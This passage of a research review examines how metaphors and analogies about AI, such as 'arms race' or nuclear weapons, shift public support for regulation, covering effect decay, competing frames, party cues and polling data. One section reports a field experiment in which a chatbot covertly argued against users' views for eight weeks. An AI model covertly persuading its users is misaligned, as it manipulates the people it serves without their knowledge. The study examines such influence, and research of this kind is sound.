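In an earlier experiment by de Vreese (2004), "strategic" news about EU enlargement, which treats politics as a contest of tactics, made people more cynical about politics than news about the issues did. A week later the difference had almost disappeared. This may be the closest thing to a delayed retest of a metaphor's effect, because strategic news resembles the "game frame" that Brugman and colleagues counted as a metaphorical concept. However, the result concerns cynicism rather than policy preferences.

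Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, gives the figures for both experiments and for two others:

| Frame | First effect | Later effect | Interval | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic news about EU enlargement | 0.44 (5-point scale) | 0.02 | 1 week | 5% |
| Special interests, in a debate about a bill | 0.71 (7-point scale) | 0.41 | 10 days | 58% |
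| Economic benefits of EU enlargement | 1.1 (7-point scale) | 0.81 | 2 weeks | 74% |
| News for or against regulating hog farms | 24.1 percentage points | 25.2 percentage points | 3 weeks | 105% |

The hog farm experiment compared two opposed stories, so its effect is the difference between two frames, like the difference between "beast" and "virus". In the special interests experiment, only about half the participants answered the second survey, and the later effect did not differ significantly from either zero or the first effect.

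*How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a systematic review by Lecheler and de Vreese, concluded that most studies find effects that outlast the first exposure. How long they last depends heavily on whether people also encounter competing frames. The review found little research on how long frames affect emotions or behaviour, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to get people to act.

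### Why some effects fade faster

Coppock proposed an explanation for these mixed results. Suppose a person's opinion is a weighted sum of the considerations they have in mind, where A, B and C stand for how strongly each one favours a policy:

- Before reading anything: 0.5A + 0.2B
- After a frame that emphasises A: 0.8A + 0.2B
- After new information, C: 0.5A + 0.2B + 0.3C

In Coppock's illustration, the frame gives more weight to an existing consideration, A, while the information adds a new one, C. Some days later, the weight on A might have fallen back to 0.6, leaving a third of the frame's effect, and the weight on C only to 0.2, leaving two-thirds of the information's effect. The model assumes that the effect of information fades more slowly.

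To test the assumption, he ran 18 experiments, most of them repeats of other researchers' work, and questioned participants again about ten days later. On average, 44 percent of the first effect remained. He had also sorted the experiments by how long he expected their effects to last:

| Main way the text was expected to work | Expected persistence | Average share left |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing existing knowledge to mind | Weak | 18% |
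| Connecting existing knowledge to a new subject, or a mixture | Moderate | 34% |
| Giving new information | Strong | 58% |

A metaphor probably belongs in the middle row. "Crime is a virus" applies what people already know about disease to crime, without adding any facts about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's third experiment supports this, since thinking of a synonym for "virus" had no effect when the report didn't apply the word to crime. As a rough guess, then, a third of a metaphor's effect would remain after ten days. The effect of an explicit analogy that teaches people something, such as how inspectors track uranium, might last longer.

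The 18 percent figure depends heavily on one experiment. Coppock gave precise estimates more weight, and his published standard errors imply that this experiment has about 85 percent of the weight in its row. Participants learned what economists thought about five policies. Coppock classed this as bringing an answer to mind, because it more or less told people which answer was correct, but it could also count as information. Without that experiment, the row's average rises to about 37 percent, slightly above the middle row. The evidence still suggests that new information lasts better than a frame, as predicted, but the order of the three rows depends on how Coppock classified this one experiment.

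Coppock also found that large effects didn't last any better than small ones, so there is no particular reason to expect a metaphor's effect to disappear faster just because it starts small.

Decay may also slow down. In Coppock's experiment with newspaper opinion pieces on five policies, 52 percent of the effect remained after ten days and 50 percent after 30. If the effect had kept halving every ten days, only about an eighth would have remained after 30. Coppock suggests that people give a new argument too much weight at first, then settle on a lower weight without forgetting it.

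*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a similar result for conversations with persuasive chatbots, with 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remaining a month later. But opinion pieces and chatbots give people arguments and facts, so neither result shows that the effect of a one-word metaphor would last a month.

### Detecting what is left

Suppose an analogy between AI and nuclear weapons raises support for a licensing law from 50 to 56 percent, and half of this 6-point effect remains two weeks later. With the comparison group still at 50 percent, the researcher then has to detect a 3-point difference.

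With the usual 80 percent chance of success, detecting the first effect takes about 1,080 people per group and detecting what remains takes about 4,350. If the comparison fades faster, the numbers soon become impractical:

| Share left | Remaining effect | People needed per group in the second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 3.5 points | about 3,200 |
| 50% | 3 points | about 4,350 |
| 34% | 2 points | about 9,400 |
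| 18% | 1.1 points | about 34,000 |

To detect the 3-point difference, the researcher needs 4,350 people per group to answer the second survey. If only half come back, as in the special interests experiment, the researcher has to start with about 8,700 per group. Asking people how strongly they support the law, instead of whether they support it, would reduce the number needed in the second survey to about 2,800 per group.

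A researcher who chose a sample size only to detect the first effect would probably miss what remained of it later. With 1,080 people per group, the second survey would have about a 29 percent chance of finding a significant difference if everyone came back, and about a 17 percent chance if half did. The researcher might then report that the effect hadn't lasted, even though half of it had. Coppock avoids this mistake by estimating the share of the effect that remains instead of testing whether the later effect is still significant.

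### Opinions formed while reading

Some people update their opinion as they read, and may later forget the article but keep the opinion. Others form an opinion only when someone asks for it, using whatever they can remember. Psychologists call the first style online processing and the second memory-based processing. Most people probably do some of each.

In two experiments for *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing messages at different times. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who formed opinions while reading had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first.

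Coppock repeated part of the experiment about the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks. After ten days, 61 percent of the effect remained, with a confidence interval from about 28 to 94 percent.

If the same pattern holds for metaphors, the best time to use one depends on the audience. People who form opinions as they read might keep their first impression from seeing AI compared to a nuclear weapon, even if a company later calls it the new electricity. People who rely on memory might go with whichever comparison they saw last. A campaign would therefore want to reach the first group early and the second shortly before a vote.

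The crime experiments suggest that metaphors influence people while they are reading. The effect didn't depend on remembering the word "beast" or "virus", and it disappeared when the word came at the end of the report. If so, that should help the effect last, but this is speculation, because the researchers tested memory only minutes later.

### Metaphors people hear for years

People may hear about the "AI arms race" hundreds of times. Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015) describe the common criticism that one-off experiments neglect how the effects of news frames accumulate. A second exposure can reinforce the first before its effect has faded.

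A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each exposure adds e points of support and a share s of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many exposures, the total just after the latest one approaches

total = e / (1 − s)

If people hear a metaphor once a month, each hearing shifts their opinion by 1 point, and 40 percent of the shift remains a month later, the total shift levels off at about 1.7 points. If they hear it every week and 80 percent remains a week later, the total levels off at 5 points. An experiment with a single exposure would measure only 1 point in either case.

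In the model, the hundredth exposure has as much effect as the first, which probably overstates the effect of repetition. Sopory and Dillard found that metaphors worked better when they were new to people, and Hauser and Schwarz expect little effect on someone who already thinks about the subject in the metaphor's terms. The true total could be much closer to the effect of the first few exposures.

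Past exposure can also hide an effect in an experiment, as may have happened when Barnes and Hicks tested the household budget analogy. If years of "arms race" headlines have already raised support for competing with China, they have raised it in the comparison group too, so the experiment may find little difference between the groups.

Earlier exposure to a metaphor can hide its effect in an experiment only if that effect has lasted. If it fades within days, most participants arrive largely unaffected and the experiment can detect it. One-off experiments are therefore better at finding effects that fade than effects that have already become part of public opinion. A positive result for a common metaphor may even be a sign that its effect doesn't last long.

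However, a survey can also exaggerate the effect that a single exposure would have in everyday life. Participants have to read the text, often with nothing else competing for their attention. FrameWorks kept its participants on each message for at least 30 seconds. Most people who come across an article about AI will skip it, skim it or read something else right after. If one person in ten saw the comparison in the example, which raised support by 6 points, support in the whole population would rise by 0.6 points at first and be 0.3 points higher two weeks later.

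### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that compared gradual, hidden persuasion with a single open attempt. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

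Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Some of the larger effect would presumably fade. But even if only 40 percent remained after a month, as in the earlier research on chatbots, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the effect of the covert argument.

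Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The same reasoning applies to metaphor experiments, whose participants can't skip the text. The result also counts against the idea that influence must be powerful if people don't notice it, since hidden persuasion had very little effect even after eight weeks.

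But the experiment didn't test metaphors. The chatbot always argued against what the person already believed, which is hard for any message to change, whereas a metaphor may reach people who have no opinion yet. The chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, so some participants may have seen few of its arguments, while newspapers can print "AI arms race" every day. The chatbot was also only one of many influences on participants over those eight weeks. When politicians, companies and journalists all use the same metaphor, people have fewer chances to hear the subject described differently.

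The small effect is also less surprising given the research on metaphor. In Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis, changing some words in a text to metaphors had an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, almost the same as the effect of eight weeks with the covert chatbot. Testing whether years of hearing one metaphor have a larger effect would take a different experiment. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to news feeds that call AI competition either an "arms race" or "competition" but are otherwise identical. They could ask people about policy after several months, and again some weeks after the feeds return to normal.

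## Whether the effects survive opposing arguments and party cues

Someone who hears AI compared to a nuclear weapon will probably also hear a company compare it to electricity, and may later learn which side their own party has taken. Most metaphor experiments leave out opposing arguments and party cues, which researchers have studied mainly with other kinds of political frame. Most of the evidence on whether an analogy's effects survive them is therefore indirect.

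### Two frames at once

In a study published in 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked Americans whether they would let a hate group hold a political rally. When the question emphasised free speech, 85 percent said yes, compared with 45 percent when it emphasised the risk of violence. That 40-point gap is an effect size (d) of about 1.2, roughly ten times the average effect of a political metaphor.

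Sniderman and Theriault also gave some people both frames. These people tended to follow their existing values, favouring the rally if they cared more about liberty and opposing it if they cared more about order. A second experiment, on government spending for the poor, had a similar result when it paired a frame about the chance to get ahead with one about higher taxes. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that experiments with only one frame exaggerate how easily politicians can push people away from their own principles.

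In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman studied what happens when one side has the better argument. They first had groups of people rate arguments about a plan to limit urban growth. The strong arguments were that the plan would preserve open space (for) and that it would have an economic cost (against). The weak ones were that it would build closer communities (for) and that voters might not understand the issue (against). Other participants then read different combinations of these arguments, with some arguments repeated.

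In Chong and Druckman's experiments, two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one, and repeating the weak one didn't help. Weak arguments sometimes backfired when people read them next to strong ones, particularly among people who knew the subject well. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of frames without eliminating it, and that a frame's quality matters more than how often people hear it.

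Political frames also had less effect when they competed in Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis. The effect was medium-sized overall but small under competition, which by the usual conventions means a drop in d from about 0.5 to about 0.2. If competition reduced the average effect of a political metaphor (0.11) in the same proportion, less than 2 points would remain. But nobody has measured this, and readers who barely notice a metaphor may not weigh it against anything.

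One experiment on AI, by Bingaman and colleagues, included competing frames. One group read both the warning and the sentence about social progress, but neither sentence had a detectable effect by itself, so there was little effect for the other to cancel.

### Rebuttals and rival analogies

An opponent of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons can rebut it or offer a rival analogy. In a rebuttal, they might argue that AI is not like a bomb because a bomb has one purpose and AI has thousands. They could instead compare AI to something else, such as electricity, and leave people to choose between the two analogies.

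A rebuttal and a rival analogy could affect opinion differently. A successful rebuttal stops people from applying conclusions about bombs to AI without giving them new ones, so it would return support for inspections roughly to where it was before the comparison. A rival analogy can lead people to new conclusions, so it could reduce support even among those who had never heard the nuclear comparison. But it might not reduce support at all. Electricity sounds useful and familiar, yet governments regulate it heavily through wiring codes, safety standards and power plant licences. Someone who accepts that AI is like electricity therefore has reason to fear it less but still want rules.

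No published experiment seems to compare the two kinds of reply to the same analogy. *Metaphorical Accounting* comes closest to testing a denial, because it compared people who read that the federal budget is like a household's with people who read that it is different. But no group read neither statement, so the difference in answers could come from the first statement, the second, or both.

Research on false news reports suggests that rebutting an analogy might not remove its whole effect. In experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Emily Thorson gave people a damaging claim about a politician and then corrected it. They accepted the correction but still thought worse of the politician than people who had never read the claim. The comparison is loose because an analogy is not a factual error, but someone who agrees that AI is not like a bomb may still feel that it is dangerous.

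A metaphor may be harder to rebut than an explicit analogy because people may not remember it. In the 2013 crime experiments, fewer than half of the participants remembered "beast" or "virus" minutes later, so an opponent who wanted to dispute the word would first have to remind people of it. If the metaphor had already influenced how they understood the report, a rebuttal might come too late. An experiment could test this by showing some readers the rebuttal before the report and others after it.

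In focus groups that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026, participants heard a script in favour of safety rules and a "techno-optimistic" script that offered something like a rival picture of AI. According to the second script, AI would rapidly improve health, longevity, food production and the economy, solve the problem of its own energy use, and be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants didn't believe many of these claims, and they didn't accept the tutor comparison either. Many already worried that AI was harming children's education and development.

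This fits Chong and Druckman's finding that weak frames do badly in competition. But Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules, and it judged the opposing arguments weak after one version of the script. A company with a large advertising budget would test many versions and drop the ones people laughed at. It might also choose a different argument. Some conservative men in the groups worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did, and concern about China was stronger among conservatives than liberals.

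### Opinion after both sides have argued

For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Participants read a briefing on each proposal, then arguments for and against it, before giving their decision. Experts from each side had checked that the briefings were accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available.

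| Proposal | Support, 2024 | Support, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before AI can make decisions in areas such as hiring or healthcare | 81% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of how companies trained it, on request | 72% | 74% | 77% | 76% |
| A ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 83% | 78% |
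| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 75% | 77% |

Between 59 and 69 percent of participants found each argument against testing and auditing convincing, such as the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 percent found each argument in favour convincing. Since 79 percent ended up supporting the tests, at least 38 percent found an argument against them convincing and supported them anyway (59 + 79 − 100 = 38). People can therefore find an argument convincing without changing sides, so campaigners who ask focus groups which arguments are convincing may overestimate how many votes those arguments would win.

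Everyone in the survey read good arguments on both sides, so it can't show how much the arguments changed anyone's mind. It does show that majorities remain after people have read both sides, which an ordinary poll question can't establish.

People usually conclude from the "arms race" metaphor that a country that slows down will lose, which is the argument made about China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports two surveys in which the polling firm Change Research asked voters to weigh stricter AI rules against American competitiveness. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters had preferred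 stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive.

These voters chose safety when they had to choose, but a majority in the 2025 survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow China's AI development. A campaign that says "we are in a race" may therefore get plenty of agreement and still lose the argument about regulation. But the trade-off in the survey was hypothetical, and people might answer differently after news that a Chinese company had overtaken every American one.

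### Eight ways to ask about oversight

The wording of a poll question is a frame too. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026, that asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ran from 59 to 78 percent:

| Wording | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
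| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |

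One of the eight questions explicitly compared reviewing AI models to reviewing new drugs. Its result, 68 percent, is 3 points higher than that of the plain question about a formal review process. This gap is about what research on political metaphors would lead us to expect, but it is also within the survey's margin of error. The questions also differed in format, since people chose between two approaches in the drug question but supported or opposed a single proposal in the plain one.

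The most popular wording also benefited from how the two options were described. The option for mandatory standards named two extreme risks, that someone could use AI to build a biological weapon and that AI could escape human control. The option against them put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which would make nearly any safeguard look good by comparison.

Changing the policy offered as an alternative to a ban appears to have had a larger effect than the drug analogy. When voters chose between no local data centres and data centres with no special rules for AI, 57 percent wanted no data centres. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with safety and security rules. The 19-point difference corresponds to a d of about 0.5. Voters need not have changed their minds to produce it, since someone can consistently prefer regulated data centres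 to none and none to unregulated ones. A campaign for a ban should therefore worry less about its metaphors than about whether its opponents can offer a credible compromise.

### How much room a large majority leaves

Analogies have little room to increase support for a policy that most people already favor. Among the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems and 6 percent did not, so an analogy could raise support by at most 14 percentage points.

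An ordinary one would add much less. Suppose support for a policy follows a bell curve, as in the earlier conversions, and an analogy has the average effect of a political metaphor (d = 0.11):

| Support before | Support after a favourable analogy | d an opposing analogy would need to cut support to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 54% | 0 |
| 65% | about 69% | 0.39 |
| 79% | about 82% | 0.81 |
| 86% | about 88% | 1.08 |

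The last column is more reassuring for supporters of regulation. An opposing analogy would need about seven times the effect of the average political metaphor to reduce support for government tests from 79 percent to an even split.

But support can stay the same for a year even if messages affect opinion. Between the Maryland surveys of 2024 and 2025, Americans heard both warnings and promises about AI, which may have cancelled each other out, as opposing frames do in experiments. If one side stopped campaigning, opinion could start to move. Support for the weapons treaty did fall by 7 points between the surveys, so these majorities can shrink.

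Most people who support AI regulation don't treat it as a priority, and an analogy could make them care more about it without changing whether they support it. It could also change which policy they want first. Someone who supports testing, audits and a treaty might rank the treaty first after reading an analogy to nuclear weapons, but testing first after reading one to medicines. Surveys that measure support for each policy separately would miss both effects.

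### When people know their party's position

To test a party cue, researchers have to put it in the message, for example by saying that Republicans in Congress oppose a bill. In the crime experiments, researchers didn't tell participants what either party thought about crime in Addison, so the party differences in the results are not evidence about party cues.

Party cues can strongly influence opinions. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* reviews several studies in which people moved towards their party's position after learning what it was. In one set of experiments, published by Geoffrey Cohen in 2003, students judged a generous or a harsh welfare policy. Without a party cue, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the harsh one. With a cue, both groups tended to support whichever policy their party backed. They denied that the party had influenced them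 but thought it would influence others. People affected by a metaphor also give other reasons for their opinions.

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested how party cues affect people's use of arguments about offshore oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some people who had come to the United States illegally as children. Participants read one argument for the policy and one against it, each rated strong or weak in an earlier test. Some learned nothing about the parties. Others learned which party supported the policy and which opposed it, and read that the parties were either not far apart or sharply divided.

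People moved towards the side with the stronger argument when they knew nothing about the parties or read that the parties were fairly close. But when they read that the parties were sharply divided, they followed their own party even if the other side had the stronger argument. They also became more confident in their opinions, although they had given the arguments less weight.

If AI policy worked this way, the choice of analogy would matter at first but very little once the parties had taken opposing sides. A good nuclear analogy would then have about the same effect on a party's supporters as a poor one.

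A larger and more recent experiment points to a different conclusion. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and reported the results in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. The 4,531 participants each answered questions about roughly five issues, giving 22,499 answers in total. Some read a message that went against the position of their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Some learned the leader's position, some got both, and some got neither.

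The party leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but the message moved people by about as much whether or not they knew their leader disagreed. According to Rand in *Have We Become Too Partisan to Be Swayed?*, people treated the leader's position and the message as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the result, which makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but they did not repeat the experiment with new participants.

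Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 percent of Republicans support licences for AI developers, a nuclear comparison raises support by 4 percentage points, and news that a Republican president opposes licences lowers it by 10.

| | No comparison | Nuclear comparison | Effect of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No party cue | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| President opposes licences, and people weigh the cue and the comparison separately | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
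| President opposes licences, and people follow the cue alone | 50% | 50% | none |

The middle row matches the findings of Tappin and colleagues, and the bottom row matches what Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus found for sharply divided parties. In the middle row, the comparison still has an effect despite the cue, but support ends up 6 points below where it began. In both cases, the president's opposition matters more to a campaign than whether the comparison keeps its effect.

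Both studies' findings may hold for the conditions they tested. Participants in the 2013 experiments read an argument from each side, so they could easily agree with their party by accepting its argument, however weak, and ignoring the other. In the 2023 study, most of the messages were opposed only by the leader's position, with no argument for it. The researchers acknowledged that people usually hear leaders' positions along with justifications from partisan media, which their cues lacked. The 2013 study also told participants how divided the parties were, and its results depended on the degree of division described.

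The 2023 result is the better guide to what a party cue does alone, because it covers 24 issues rather than two. But in practice, cues usually come with arguments. A president who opposes AI licences will probably also say that the country is in a race with China, so the public will hear the cue and a rival metaphor together.

### Where the parties stand on AI

Party cues on AI regulation have so far been weak or mixed. *How New Issues Become Polarized* studied the early years of AI policy using a survey and case studies of legislators. It found broad support for regulation in both parties, even for kinds that might have been controversial, partly because AI was a new issue without settled coalitions or established party cues. The study lists four things that could make AI a partisan issue: competing definitions of the problem, disagreement over policy tools, which interest groups take part,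 and which part of government handles it. Analogies bear most directly on how the problem is defined, since calling AI a weapon, a product or a race defines it differently.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials were already less supportive of regulating AI in surveys from 2022 and 2023, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

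Among the public, opinion on domestic safety rules is similar across parties. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted the off switch, and 82 and 77 percent, respectively, preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, about two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, with little difference between parties. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* contrasts this with gaps of 65 to 76 points on most other issues. The center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans said she would have done about the same, which suggests that many people don't connect the issue with either party.

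Republican voters have also disagreed with their leaders. The White House published a plan opposing AI regulation shortly before the Maryland survey, in which 84 percent of Republicans supported government tests. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies, although Republican leaders had twice tried to stop states from regulating them. This could mean that people resist party cues on AI, or equally that few of them had heard the cues. Only an experiment that tells people their party's position can distinguish between these explanations.

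The parties are more divided on questions about companies and other countries. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats' views had since become much less favourable and Republicans' more favourable. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 54 percent of Republicans, but only 34 percent of Democrats, considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. An arms race metaphor therefore appeals to a goal that more Republicans than Democrats already consider important.

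The nuclear comparison is harder to place. It can lead to a treaty, and how far the parties disagree about international action depends on the question:

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate AI rules with other countries instead of acting independently | about 60% | about 40% |
| Coordinate with allies on AI standards | 55% | 49% |
| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% |

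The first row comes from a May 2026 survey by Fox News (2026), the second from the AI Policy Institute and the third from the Maryland survey. The choice between coordination and independence may have reminded Republicans of a familiar argument about national sovereignty in a way that a question about banning a particular weapon did not. The Maryland participants had also read arguments before answering, and autonomous weapons are a narrower subject than AI as a whole. Even so, a campaign that compares AI to nuclear weapons would probably lose fewer Republicans by proposing a specific treaty than by praising international cooperation. In the Engagious groups, most of the conservative men who worried about China supported a binding international agreement because it would restrain China too.

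The drug comparison may also divide the parties more than the plain wording does. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a formal review process in an AI Policy Institute poll. Overall support was 68 percent, the same as for the question that mentioned new drugs, so the article is probably reporting responses to that question. On the plain question, 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans were in favour. If the match is right, the extra support for the version with the analogy came almost entirely from Democrats. But that version also offered a "light touch" alternative, which could have appealed to Republicans regardless of the analogy. The 12-point gap is also wider than the 11 points the institute reports as the largest party gap in its survey, so one of the figures may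 be wrong.

### An AI analogy against a party cue

No published experiment seems to have varied both the analogy people were given for AI and what they were told about a party's position on AI policy. There seem to be no such experiments with metaphors for crime or any other subject either.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment on whether Americans discount bad news about their own party. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others read about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. The researchers also asked whether the development of powerful AI should stop immediately. In one group of 1,477 people, who on average rated the Republican Party far above the Democratic Party, 41 percent said yes. The experiment doesn't test a party cue on AI policy, because participants learned that a party had misused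 AI, not that it supported or opposed a law.

A direct test would need four groups within each party. One would read a literal warning about AI, another the same warning with an analogy, a third the literal warning with the party's position, and a fourth the warning with both. The researcher would compare the analogy's effect with and without the party's position. That position would have to be real or at least believable, and if it was invented, the researcher would have to tell participants afterwards.

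Such a study would have to be large. Comparing two effects involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed in each group. If the analogy had an effect of d = 0.11 and the cue removed it completely, an 80 percent chance of detecting this would take

n = 2 × 15.7 / 0.11² ≈ 2,600

people in each group, or about 10,400 from one party. If the cue only halved the analogy's effect, it would take about four times as many. The researcher could reduce these numbers by asking each person about several policies, as Tappin and colleagues did.

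The test would also be most informative if run soon. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Once the parties have taken clear sides, participants will already know the cue, so the experiment will have no comparison group that hasn't heard it.
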